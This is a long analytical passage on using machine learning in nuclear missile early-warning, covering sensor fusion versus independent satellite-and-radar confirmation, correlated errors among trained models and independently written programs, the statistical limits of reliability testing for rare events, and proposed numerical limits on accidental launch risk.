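Sakellariou, Votis and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Sensor Fusion for UAV Classification Based on Feature Maps*, tested feature fusion on a smaller problem with similar sensors. They flew drones over open ground in Greece and recorded them with a thermal camera, an ordinary camera and a radar. Each sensor had its own neural network. The fusion model took features from the middle of those networks, before their final output, and classified each object as a drone or a false alarm such as a bird. The team trained and tuned it on 17,633 samples from 26 recordings and tested it on three others. They scored the models by F1, which combines the share of drones found with the share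 of reports that are correct. The score rose from 0.91 with the thermal camera alone to 0.93 with both cameras and 0.95 with all three sensors.

The true gain is probably smaller. The thermal model was tested on 1,045 drone samples and the three-sensor model on only 435, because the researchers discarded every detection they could not match across all the sensors. Objects that all three sensors can detect may be easier to classify. The researchers also paired each camera sample with the nearest radar sample that had the same true label. A live system would not have these labels and might pair a drone on camera with a bird on radar, which could not happen in this test.

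Even with that help, the three-sensor model wrongly classified 92 of 1,521 harmless objects (6 percent) as drones and missed 13 of the 435 drones. Sakellariou and his co-authors acknowledge that the discarded detections could have been useful in a live system, and they recommend using models for one or two sensors when data are missing. Without those models, the system could not have classified the other 610 drone samples. It would in effect have required all three sensors to detect an object, a stricter rule than its designers intended.

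Developers of missile warning systems would have the same difficulty finding matched examples. American satellites record many short-range missiles in regional wars, but most of these presumably never come into view of the large warning radars. The developers would therefore have plenty of infrared examples but far fewer with matching radar data.

### The objection to a single verdict

Richter and Tom raise the main objection to fusion in their article on China. They cite a Pentagon report of December 2025, which says China now has both infrared satellites and large radars to detect incoming missiles, so that it can strike back before the first warheads explode. China therefore has the two types of sensor that dual phenomenology needs. But a command centre can apply the requirement only if it knows which sensor produced each detection, and that information can be lost when a model merges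 the data into a single assessment. Richter and Tom think that, with an attack apparently minutes away, operators might rely on a fused assessment with a high confidence score instead of checking whether two separate systems agree.

In the bell-curve example, a satellite reading of 6 and a radar reading of 0 produce the same fused score as readings of 3 from both. An operator who sees only the score can't tell whether one sensor or both detected something, although dual phenomenology exists to make that distinction.

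Other specialists share the concern. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), participants in a February 2026 roundtable thought that using AI to integrate data from early-warning sites might increase the risk of accidental error. In a paper for the 2025 workshop, Jon Wolfsthal and Oliver Stephenson of the Federation of American Scientists urged great caution about anything that makes it harder to trace automated decisions to responsible officials. Neither the roundtable nor the workshop produced measurements.

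The Chinese research that Richter and Tom cite is mostly about speed and automation. Xue and colleagues, whose military units the article links to the Korla missile test complex in Xinjiang, designed a multi-sensor system to recognise ballistic missiles faster and with less human work. Two other studies by authors linked to the Chinese military, from 2017 and 2018, used AI-assisted models to combine several sensors' measurements of a missile's characteristics into one output. Several Chinese analysts also expect AI to help distinguish real alarms from false ones and give leaders more time.

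Richter and Tom infer that Chinese experts prefer technical remedies for false alarms to procedural ones, which might slow a response. Nearly all the specific proposals they found are technical, such as a 2021 method that combines several scans around a target's predicted position. A 2020 Chinese military textbook stresses rapid response and hardly mentions false alarms. In November 2025, China's National Defense University praised an official at a Rocket Force research academy for removing security measures that slowed command and control. But a 2021 article in the Chinese military's newspaper used the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 to argue against automated retaliation, and in 2024 Xi Jinping and President Biden affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

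This is reasonable evidence of what Chinese engineers publish, but weak evidence of what a Chinese commander has to do before a launch, because a secret launch procedure would not appear in engineering journals. The public descriptions of the US Space Force's false-track software don't discuss dual phenomenology either, yet the United States requires it. Richter and Tom accept that fusion does not prove China lacks this requirement. They conclude that its status is hard to assess with high confidence, although their summary says that China "likely lacks" it. They would change their view if they found evidence that fused results are only advisory, separate assessments for each type of sensor, or more discussion of false alarms among Chinese leaders. So far they have found little of this.

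### Keeping separate assessments beside the fused one

Supporters of fusion can point to advantages that a strict two-sensor rule lacks. Richter and Tom write that fusion can reduce the effect of noise in any one sensor, keep working when a sensor fails and produce a result sooner. If the radar in the example broke down, the strict rule could confirm nothing, while a weighted rule could still use the satellite alone, with 95 percent detection and 1 percent false event reports. But the command centre would have to know that it was relying on one sensor, or it would treat the warning as stronger than it was.

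A system could also keep separate satellite and radar assessments alongside the fused one and show the operator all three. The fused assessment could alert people early, while a warning to leaders would still require the satellite and the radar each to confirm the attack. Each separate assessment would have to use only its own sensor's data. If the radar software lowered its threshold because the satellite had already reported a missile, its confirmation would partly repeat the satellite's report.

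| Design | Main advantage | Main weakness | Separate confirmation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sensors must report | Very few false event reports | More missed missiles; stops working if one sensor fails | Yes |
| Either sensor is enough | Fewest missed missiles | About twice the false event reports of one sensor | No |
| Fused score alone | Good error rates on average; can survive the loss of a sensor | One extreme reading can raise the alarm, and the score does not reveal this | No |
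| Fused score for the alert, both sensors for the warning to leaders | Early alert without giving up the second check | Confirmation still waits for the slower sensor | Yes, if each assessment uses only its own data |

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation similarly recommends that decision-makers always be able to check an AI system's conclusions against independent sources, and that early warning keep working if the AI fails. It also suggests using several algorithms trained on different data. That would help against bad training data, but two algorithms analyzing data from the same satellite would have the same reflected sunlight in their input, so their agreement would not be dual phenomenology.

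By the same reasoning, an AI classifier that reads only radar data could supply the radar confirmation, as older software does. A fused verdict could not count as one of the two confirmations, because it already combines the radar and satellite data. If each sensor's detection has a ratio of 95, the correct total for both is 9,025. A command centre that counted the fused verdict and the radar report as separate confirmations would multiply by 95 again and overstate the evidence by a factor of 95. The mistake would be worst when the fused verdict rested almost entirely on the radar, because the centre would then be counting one sensor twice.

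Public American policy does not settle the question. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 declares that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. It mentions how weapons function, the validation of commanders' messages and the human actions needed to carry out a president's decision, but not the separate confirmation of a warning. Participants in the 2025 workshop knew of no agreed American guidance for judging where AI should be used in nuclear command systems.

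### The Pentagon's request for a fusion engine

In September 2026, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit asked companies for AI software that combines live video, satellite imagery, radar and other sensor feeds, geographic data and classified intelligence reports. The request, *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, does not mention nuclear warning, and Peck presents it mainly as help for missile defence crews, who must decide quickly where to use scarce interceptors. But its problem statement covers space and missile threats in general, so the Pentagon could later apply the software to strategic warning.

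Besides the five-second limit and the confidence scores, DIU requires the software to support three workflows. With an analyst in the loop, a person must act before the process continues. With a human on the loop, the system proceeds while a person supervises and can intervene. In an automated workflow, no person takes part at that stage. DIU also wants a direct connection that lets the software drive automated command-and-control systems. The request does not specify which alerts would go to which workflow, and for strategic warning that choice would matter more than a few seconds of speed.

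DIU does require transparent reasoning and data provenance, meaning a record of where the data came from. This partly meets Richter and Tom's objection, since an investigator could trace an alert back to its sources. But an operator also needs to know whether the radar data alone would support the alarm, and the provenance record doesn't show this. It lists both sensors as sources whether the satellite reads 6 and the radar reads 0, or both read 3. DIU does not request separate assessments by sensor type.

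The five-second limit would do little to speed up confirmation of an intercontinental attack, because most of the delay comes from waiting for the missile to rise into the radar's view. During that wait, a fused alert would rely on satellite data and perhaps intelligence reports. If the software gave an intelligence report of enemy preparations the same weight as a radar detection, that report and one satellite detection would score 9,025, the same as a satellite detection and a radar detection together. The operator could see this score before the missile came into the radar's view.

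## Looking for failures that several safeguards share

Requiring a satellite and a radar to agree cuts false event reports a hundredfold only if their errors are independent. In a shared-cause failure, one cause makes several supposedly separate safeguards fail together, so their errors are not independent. Falcone and his co-authors fear that machine learning would make such failures more likely even while it made individual errors rarer. Simple arithmetic settles part of that claim. The rest depends on how often learned systems make the same mistakes, which researchers have measured in other fields but not in missile warning.

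### The arithmetic of a shared cause

In the earlier example, a satellite and a radar each produce a false event report for 1 percent of harmless events, and both do so together for 0.01 percent if their errors are independent. If a tenth of each sensor's false reports come from a cause that affects both, that cause alone produces a joint false report in 0.1 percent of harmless events. The other false reports, 0.9 percent at each sensor, coincide by chance in about 0.008 percent. The joint rate is then about 0.108 percent, about eleven times the rate if errors were independent.

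A learned classifier then removes 80 percent of each sensor's false reports but none of the shared ones. Each sensor's rate drops to 0.2 percent, but the joint rate drops by only 7 percent, to about 0.100 percent. Engineers who evaluated each sensor separately would correctly report an 80 percent improvement.

A classifier can also improve each sensor only slightly and still greatly reduce the joint false-alarm rate. If it removed only the shared false reports, it would cut each sensor's false-report rate from 1 to 0.9 percent, but it would cut the joint rate by 93 percent.

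| What the classifier does | False reports from each sensor | False reports from both at once | Chance that the second sensor confirms a false report from the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1% | 0.108% | 11% |
| Removes 80% of each sensor's false reports, none of them shared | 0.2% | 0.100% | 50% |
| Removes 80% of the shared and the separate ones alike | 0.2% | 0.020% | 10% |
| Removes only the shared ones | 0.9% | 0.008% | 0.9% |
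| Removes 80% of both kinds but adds a new shared cause in 0.1% of events | 0.3% | 0.120% | 40% |

In the second row, the critics are right that a larger share of the remaining failures happen together. The system is still slightly safer than before because joint false reports are a little rarer. The danger is that officers may keep treating the second sensor's agreement as strong evidence, even though it now agrees with half of the first sensor's false reports.

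In the last row, each sensor produces 70 percent fewer false reports, but joint false reports become more common. A new shared cause that affected only nine harmless events in 10,000 would cancel the whole benefit.

The same applies to missed attacks. If two sensors each miss 5 percent of missiles independently, a command centre that accepts a report from either one misses 0.25 percent. If a fifth of each sensor's misses have a shared cause, such as a new missile that neither classifier has been trained on, the centre misses about 1.2 percent.

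### Five routes, most of them old

At least five routes lead to a shared failure, and hand-written software already has versions of nearly all of them.

| Route | With hand-written software | What learning changes |
|---|---|---|
| Common training data | Engineers may set thresholds at several sites from the same recordings | Every classifier inherits a wrong label or a missing type of event, and nobody can find the error by reading the rule |
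| Common simulator | Engineers already rely on simulations of missiles that they have never observed | Classifiers need many more examples, so they depend more on the simulator |
| Same pretrained model or supplier | One contractor's code may run at several sites | Separate teams can adapt one general model and unknowingly keep the same weakness |
| One update sent to every site | A programming error can reach all sites at once | Retraining for one new weapon can change verdicts on unrelated events |
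| One physical event that affects several sensors | This happens whatever the software | Training can help if the examples include the event |

Only the pretrained model is a really new source of shared failures. Updates may spread errors more easily once the Missile Defense Agency's radar software keeps its classification data in a separate file, because one bad file could reach every radar.

Safeguards can share a cause of failure that people overlook for years. On 24 November 1961, all communication links between SAC headquarters and NORAD failed, which also cut SAC off from the three early warning radar sites. According to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, the supposedly redundant lines all ran through one relay station, where a motor had overheated. An attack on the radar sites could also have caused the silence. The crew of a B-52 bomber near Thule ruled that out when they reached the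 radar station there by radio.

Identical copies of software can also fail together. In June 1980 officers recognised the faulty chip's error partly because the numbers differed between command posts. If each post had run its own copy of one classifier on the same misleading data, all of them would have received the same wrong answer.

Separate software offers little protection against a false alarm when the rocket is real. The Norwegian research rocket of 1995 had a hot plume and a solid body, so an infrared satellite in the right place would have confirmed the Russian radar's report. Dual phenomenology, the use of two different kinds of sensor to confirm an attack, can establish that a rocket exists but not its purpose.

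### Programs written apart that failed together

Long before machine learning, engineers hoped that programmers working separately would make independent errors. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the majority output. Knight and Leveson tested the idea in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), using a simplified missile defence program. The program read simulated radar echoes, checked 15 conditions and decided whether to launch an interceptor.

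Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote the program from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more. Six versions never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time.

But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 tests. If the programs had failed independently, the expected number would have been 127, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post on software research. In two tests, eight programs failed at once.

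About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision of the task. More than one programmer tested whether three points lay on a straight line by looking for an angle of zero and forgot about 180 degrees. Students at both universities made the common mistakes, and so did the most experienced real-time programmer among them, apparently because some parts of the problem were hard.

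The count of 1,255 somewhat overstates the danger, because two programs could fail the same test through different errors. A program failed a test if any of its 241 results was wrong, and only one of those results was the decision to launch. Supporters of N-version programming also criticized the experiment. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of these critics had described it inaccurately. The two had claimed only that the method might be less reliable than it would be if the programs failed independently, not that it was useless.

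Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to AI coding agents, which write and correct software with little human help. They used 23 AI models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the first 200 tests. In the next million tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, where 115 such cases were expected. Most of the faulty programs made the same geometry mistake. They calculated the circle that passes through three points, but the specification asked for the smallest circle that contains them.

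Ron and colleagues also formed every possible group of three programs and used each group's majority answer. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, which they consider strong evidence that the method is useful. But one very bad program, with 10,469 failures, accounts for more than half of the 387. Without it, the average for a single program would be about 173. Voting worked very well against errors that only that program made, but it could not help when two members of a group shared the circle mistake. Nearly a third of the groups still failed on some tests.

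### How alike are the mistakes of trained models?

Programmers write rules, while a classifier's rule comes from examples, so studies of trained models are closer to the critics' concern. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, compared 16 image-recognition networks using a measure called error consistency:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

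Two networks agree on a picture if both classify it correctly or both get it wrong. The statistic κ measures how far their agreement exceeds chance. It is 0 if their errors overlap no more than chance would produce, and 1 if they fail on exactly the same pictures. If each network is right 80 percent of the time, they would agree on 68 percent of pictures by chance. If they actually agree on 90 percent, κ is 0.69.

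The highest κ that Geirhos and colleagues found was 0.79, between two networks of different designs, with 18 and 121 layers. All 16 networks had learned from the same collection of photographs, which may explain much of the similarity. People made different mistakes from the networks. On pictures that combined one object's shape with another's texture, κ was only 0.07 between a standard network and people, compared with 0.33 between one person and another. Newer vision models are somewhat closer to people, with values of 0.15 to 0.45 in *LAION-C* (2025).

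This gives some support to Falcone and colleagues' complaint about an upgrade that removes the operator's access to raw sensor data. A person examining the original signal may be a more independent check than a second network.

The biggest comparisons use large language models. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the third expected if they chose among the wrong answers at random. Coming from the same company raised the figure by only about two percentage points. More accurate models also had more similar errors, a pattern like the one in the second row of the table above. Perhaps, as models improve, their individual mistakes disappear first, and the remaining errors are on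 questions that are hard for all of them.

The overlap varies widely with the task. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), forecasting errors of models from three companies had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) found correlations of 0.38 to 0.65 among five models on everyday calculations, which leaves more room for one model to correct another.

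Studies also disagree about whether related models make more similar errors. *Hidden Clones* (2026) examined 17 models that interpret pictures and text. Their errors clustered by model family, and together the models were worth fewer than three independent voters. But *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), in which models estimated unknown quantities, found no clear difference between models of the same family and others.

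*Ten Architectures, One Error* (Faghih, Ashrafi and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence to infrared warning. The researchers trained ten kinds of classifier, from simple statistical methods to modern neural networks, to identify land cover from the light that each pixel of an aerial image recorded in 204 narrow wavelength bands. They ran each classifier five times and tested it on 39,191 pixels. All ten got the same 1,156 pixels wrong in every run. If their errors had been independent, it is unlikely that all ten would have got even one of the same pixels wrong, even if each had misclassified about 30 percent of them.

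In most of these shared errors, the classifiers confused one type of land cover with another that gave off very similar light. Changing the classifier did not solve this because the problem was in the data. A warning satellite could have the same problem if sunlight and a rocket plume looked alike in the bands it measures.

These studies compared models that received the same input, so their results apply only partly to missile warning. They strengthen the case against counting two classifiers that use one satellite's data as two safeguards. They are much weaker evidence about a satellite classifier and a radar classifier, which receive different measurements and would share errors mainly because of their training labels, their simulator or the event itself. No public study measures how many errors such a pair shares.

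### When a backup becomes the hazard

Adding a safeguard can also create a new way to fail. The political scientist Scott Sagan made this argument about guards at nuclear facilities in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). An extra guard might be a traitor who disables the rest. Guards may become lax because they rely on each other, and managers who feel better protected may take greater risks.

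Sagan had earlier applied similar reasoning to nuclear warning in his book *The Limits of Safety*. SAC kept a B-52 in the air near Thule partly as a backup, so that its crew could check on the radar site if communications failed. The arrangement helped in 1961. But in January 1968 a B-52 on this duty crashed near the site with four nuclear weapons on board. There was no nuclear explosion, though one could have destroyed the radar and cut its communications, which is what officers would have expected in a Soviet attack.

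A learned classifier could become this kind of hazard if it were able to raise an alarm by itself. It could also do less visible harm if the satellite crew released doubtful reports because they expected the radar's software to catch any mistake.

Whether extra safeguards help or hurt depends on how much they weaken each other. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, reworked an example of Sagan's in which one guard is 75 percent effective and each extra guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. With six guards, effectiveness falls to zero. If each extra guard instead makes the others 5 percent less effective than they were, the guards' combined effectiveness rises to nearly 100 percent. Bunn knew of no public data that could show which assumption was right, and he recommended collecting some in exercises.

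*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated Sagan's three mechanisms and found support for two, including shared-cause failure. A simulation can show that a mechanism is possible, but not how often it operates at a real guard post or command centre.

### Ways to keep failures apart

The easiest remedy is to use different types of model. It requires a second classifier and a procedure for disagreements, which may have to work within seconds. The evidence for it is mixed. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 language models write programs for 224 problems. Voting among five programs from a mix of models raised the share of fully correct results from 88 to 91 percent, which was 44 percent of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came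 from one model, voting achieved less than 30 percent of the possible gain.

Choosing models from different suppliers is a poor way to get different errors. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), using a checker from another model family did not reduce shared mistakes. The arrangement whose errors overlapped least with those of the judge it replaced gave the largest improvement, ten percentage points. The one with the most overlap gave the smallest, three points. The experiment covered only six arrangements, but it suggests that engineers should measure how much errors overlap before adding models for variety.

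Giving two teams separate data would leave each with less to train on. The Space Force's proof-of-concept study may have contained only about 83 real events, so each team would get about 41, and both classifiers would probably get worse. Knight and Leveson's students worked separately, but their programs still shared errors. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) analysed the faults in those programs and concluded that minor differences in working environment would do little to prevent such errors. Separate data might help more than separate teams, particularly if one team used real recordings and the other a simulator, but the available studies don't test this for sensors.

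A simple physical check outside the learned system looks more promising for the alarms that warning officers fear most. After its engine stops, a ballistic missile above the atmosphere follows a path determined by gravity. A short hand-written program could use the radar's measurements to test whether an object is on such a path. Suppose, with invented figures, that the check rejected 90 percent of joint false reports and 1 percent of real missiles. In the second row of the table, the joint rate would fall from 0.100 to 0.010 percent, while a system that had detected 90 percent of missiles would detect about 89 percent.

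The check could not run until the radar could see the object. It might reject a manoeuvring hypersonic missile, and it would accept a research rocket. The best evidence for it comes from 1979 and 1980, when officers consulted the sensors directly and found that NORAD's warnings were false. Those cases show that an outside check can work, but there are too few to give a success rate.

Leveson, one of the two researchers behind the 1986 experiment, favours simple safeguards and would keep AI out of nuclear command systems altogether. In *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2019), she attributes the harmless outcome of past false alarms mostly to conservative engineering. She also warns that an accident can happen without any part failing. NASA lost its Mars Polar Lander after the landing legs produced a spurious signal as they unfolded. Engineers expected that signal,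 but the software treated it as touchdown and shut off the engines. A physical check could go wrong in a similar way if a classifier had already smoothed the tracks it received into plausible missile paths, so the check needs the original measurements.

Tests for joint errors can show whether any of these remedies is working. Engineers would replay the same harmless events through both sensors' software and count how often both produce a false report. At the rates in the first row of the table, 10,000 harmless events should produce about 11 joint false reports, compared with one if the errors were independent. The main difficulties are matching satellite and radar recordings of the same event and keeping those recordings out of the training data.

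Such a test can measure only the causes that occurred while the sensors were recording. Engineers can add simulated faults, but if both development teams also used the same simulator for training, the test would not reveal the simulator's own mistakes. Shared misses are even harder to count, because there are no recordings of a nuclear attack. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli concluded that experiments cannot establish independence between programs at the extreme reliability that life-critical systems require.

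## Working out how much testing a rare event needs

A system can pass every trial in a test and still have a failure rate above zero. The upper limit that the test puts on that rate depends mainly on the number of trials, and a missile warning system gets very few trials of the events it exists to detect.

### The rule of three

Suppose that a classifier discards each real missile with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that it discards none of n missiles is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians take the value of p that makes this chance 5 percent as the 95 percent upper bound on the miss rate, because at any higher rate a perfect score would be less likely than that. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives a p of about 3/n, known as the rule of three, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. A perfect score on 300 missiles therefore still allows a miss rate of 1 percent. If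 the classifier misses one missile, the upper bound rises to about 4.7/n.

The Space Force's false-track software discarded no real events in its trial. The published account does not give the number of real events, but if the trial had the usual mix of real and false tracks, there were about 83. The upper bound on the miss rate would then be 3/83, or 3.6 percent. At the reported volume of about 65 real events a year, the software could be discarding about two a year. Its miss rate may be far lower, but software that discarded 1 percent of real events would have had a 43 percent chance of discarding none of the 83.

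The figure of two a year depends less than the percentage does on how many missiles the satellites detect. If American satellites detect 403 missiles a year, as the Chinese review reported for 2014, the trial's tracks, which represent about 15 months of normal volume, would have included some 517 missiles. The bound would then drop to 0.6 percent, but 0.6 percent of 403 is still about two a year. As long as the tracks have the usual mix, the annual figure depends only on the length of the record.

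If the team added real events from older records, the result is stronger. A perfect score on 1,000 would limit the losses to about one every five years. It is weaker if the events were not independent. Missiles of one type, fired together from one place, look much alike to a satellite, and a classifier that recognises the first will probably recognise the rest. If the 83 events came in 20 salvos and each salvo counts as one trial, the bound rises to 14 percent. (For such small numbers the shortcut runs slightly high, so this figure comes from the exact formula.)

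| Claim, at 95 percent confidence | Record needed, with no failures | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Discards fewer than 1 in 100 real events | 300 real events | 5 years at 65 events a year; 9 months at 403 |
| Discards fewer than 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 real events | 46 years; 7 years |
| Discards fewer than 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 real events | 460 years; 74 years |
| Sends leaders fewer than one false warning per century | 300 years of operation | 300 years |

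The last row uses years as trials, and three divided by 300 years is 1 percent a year, or one false warning per century. The Thule radar began operating in 1960. Even if no false warning has reached a president in the 66 years since, that record only rules out a rate higher than about one every 22 years.

The record also covers a series of different systems. Whenever engineers replace or retrain the software, the count for the new version starts from zero. SciTec's planned deliveries of warning software average one every six months. Six months without a false warning to leaders would support an upper bound of six such warnings a year.

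### Why faster computers do not remove the limit

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers a system that may fail only once in a billion ten-hour missions. Such a system would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or more than a million years, before it failed. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the average wait for a first failure to 114 years. A warning agency could not shorten its wait this way, because all the copies would receive the same events.

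Finding and repairing errors doesn't shorten the wait enough. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analysed, a program failed on 98 percent of inputs after the first repair and on less than 0.1 percent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 errors to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) shows the same diminishing returns in a military command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, but the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testing finds the errors that cause frequent failures first, and the rest are hard to find. In one set of large programs, about a third of the errors each caused trouble only once in 5,000 years of running.

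Littlewood and Strigini also calculate the chance that a system that has run without failure will continue to do so. Someone who starts with no opinion about the system should give it only a 50 percent chance of running as long again. By their formula, a system that has run for 30 years without failure has a 23 percent chance of getting through the next 100. A more confident forecast needs other evidence, such as the record of very similar systems. In their example, someone who tests for 1,000 hours and wants to claim a million has to be almost certain of the claim before the test begins.

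Butler and Finelli allow that extreme reliability can be measured in one case, when a system receives inputs rarely and testers can run each one quickly. With one input a day and a tenth of a second per test, the testing time falls from their million years to 16 months. This looks encouraging for missile warning, where about nine false tracks arrive an hour. At a tenth of a second each, a computer could classify 100,000 recorded tracks in under three hours.

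But it would then have used up the recordings, and running them again would add no new trials. The testers also need to know the right answer for every track. Twenty years after their first paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, found that cheap computing had allowed far longer simulated tests. The main doubt was now whether engineers could trust the test equipment and its reference answers. They also rejected the idea, which others had attributed to them, that one numerical limit applies to all software. What engineers can claim depends on the system and the evidence they can collect about it.

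### What the recordings leave out

All these figures assume that the future will resemble the test. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program's reliability depends on the environment it runs in, and that they knew of no way to use a measurement from one environment to predict reliability in another. The environment during a nuclear attack would be very different from that of an ordinary month at Buckley.

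Nobody has ever fired hundreds of intercontinental missiles at once. In such an attack, the plumes might be so close together that the software would join one missile's detections to another's track. The designers of the large American warning radars had to plan for a mass attack, as Hruby and Miller note, but there is no recording of one to test the radars against.

An attacker might also begin by damaging the warning system. Hruby and Miller point out that there is very little data on warning systems failing, so developers would have to construct it. Developers can delete one satellite's data from a real recording and test the classifier on the rest. This shows how well the classifier works when a satellite is lost, but not when a damaged satellite keeps sending wrong measurements.

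Unusual weather and sunlight are harder to plan for. A background condition that occurs once in ten years on average has an 88 percent chance of being absent from 15 months of logs. Conditions that appear in the logs may still be too rare to test properly. If 10 of the 83 assumed real events occurred close to a sun glint, detecting all 83 would put an upper bound of 3.6 percent on the overall miss rate, but 26 percent on the miss rate near glints.

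Data on past launches can't include new missiles. The gap is widest for hypersonic missiles, for which Hruby and Miller (2021) found little data suitable for training. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) write in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that there is also "zero actual data" on which signs reliably show that a nuclear attack is imminent. They were discussing software that advises leaders about an enemy's preparations, whereas a launch detector has real launches to learn from. But the lack of data would matter again if developers fed intelligence reports into a fused warning.

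### Simulated launches and the intelligence behind them

Developers can fill some of these gaps with simulation. They estimate the missile's engine, fuel and flight path, then calculate how bright its plume should be at each altitude and wavelength. They allow for absorption by the air and noise in the sensor, and add the result to a real recording of the background. They can simulate thousands of launches of a missile they have never seen fly, in any weather.

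Falcone and colleagues object to the first step because an error in the intelligence about a foreign missile passes into every simulated launch, and there may be too few real launches to reveal it. This is a strong objection because more simulation doesn't help. Suppose a classifier finds all of 10,000 simulated launches of a new missile. The rule of three puts its miss rate below 0.03 percent, provided that the simulation is accurate. But suppose there is also a 10 percent chance that the intelligence is badly wrong, in which case the classifier would miss half the real missiles. The expected miss rate is then about 5 percent, more than 100 times the bound from the simulation, and it would still be about 5 percent after a million simulated launches. Littlewood and Strigini recommend making such assumptions explicit and, to be cautious, counting the system as failed whenever one of them is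 false. That would raise the figure to 10 percent.

Proponents can reply that developers have more real data than this suggests. Countries test their missiles before they rely on them, and an infrared satellite that observes a test records the actual plume, even if intelligence about the missile was wrong. Space launchers have plumes much like those of long-range missiles. Recent regional wars have added many hundreds of launches of shorter-range missiles, often in large salvos and in all kinds of weather. Developers can use all these launches to check whether a simulator predicts plumes correctly, which Falcone and colleagues fear they will be unable to do.

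The reply works better for familiar types of missile than for new ones. After three test flights of a new missile, all correctly classified, the upper bound on the miss rate for that type is still 63 percent. Short-range rockets burn out long before an intercontinental missile would, so recordings from regional wars give little information about the later minutes of its powered flight. Countries can also keep some features of a missile out of their tests.

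Another reply is that hand-written software has the same gap. An engineer who sets a brightness threshold for an untested missile relies on the same intelligence as the developer of a simulator. Horowitz and colleagues argue that the analysts who write rules for software that judges an enemy's intentions may not know the real signs of an attack either. Hruby and Miller add that rule-based software fails in conditions for which nobody wrote a rule, and that machine learning usually covers many more conditions if it has enough data.

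This is right about the missing knowledge, but engineers can allow for it differently in the two kinds of software. If intelligence suggests that a new missile has a brightness of 10 units, an engineer can set the threshold at 5 and accept more false tracks. Littlewood and Strigini observe that builders of mechanical systems get much of their safety from such margins, and that most software has no measurable stress against which to set one. A brightness threshold allows a margin because brightness can be measured. A classifier that weighs dozens of features has no single setting that makes it safer against a missile that is dimmer, slower and shorter-burning than expected. Its developers can lower the score at which it accepts a track, but they can't tell in advance how low an unfamiliar missile will score.

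### A numerical limit on accidental launch

In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, Saltini and Pan (2024) propose that governments first agree on how much risk is acceptable, then require every design to stay below it. They suggest limiting the chance of accidental nuclear launch to less than one in 10 million per year. They think a promise to keep people in control of nuclear weapons is too weak by itself, because people can fail too and the promise sets no level of safety.

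Their model is civil nuclear power. American regulators at first prescribed particular safety features. From 1975 they also began to estimate the probability of accidents, and by 1986 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had adopted a benchmark of less than one large release of radioactive material per million years of reactor operation. Designers may choose how to meet such a target. The commission explains this approach with the example of a skydiver, whose parachute must open above 5,000 feet but may be opened by a rip cord or an automatic device.

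Nobody could verify Saltini and Pan's limit by waiting, because the rule of three would require 30 million years without an accidental launch. They propose an event tree instead, which starts from an initiating fault and multiplies the probabilities that each safeguard fails. In their example, AI software reports a threat that does not exist. Other systems may correct the data automatically, or operators may check the original sensor readings. If both safeguards fail, the false threat becomes the basis for strike recommendations. Analysts would add up the risk from all initiating faults and compare the total with the limit.

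Suppose, using invented numbers, that one convincing false threat arises each year. Automatic checks fail to stop it one time in 1,000, operators then accept it one time in 100, and leaders then launch one time in 100. The yearly risk of a mistaken launch is one in 10 million, which meets the limit. But if the data that get past the automatic checks also mislead operators half the time, the risk is fifty times the limit. Analysts would therefore need to measure how often operators fail when the automatic checks have already failed. The tree also leaves out faults that nobody has thought of. Before October 1960, for example, an analyst would almost certainly not have listed the rising moon.

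Civil regulators accept much more modest reliability claims for software. According to *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, the best claim that current methods can justify for any single computer-based safety system is one failure in 10,000 demands, or occasions when the system has to act. Without a strong justification, the limit is about three failures in ten demands. Testers can demonstrate the stricter figure with about 30,000 failure-free demands at 95 percent confidence, or 46,000 at 99 percent. But if a warning system faced one convincing false threat a year, software with that failure rate would let one through every 10,000 years on average, and people and other equipment would have to reduce the risk by another factor of 1,000.

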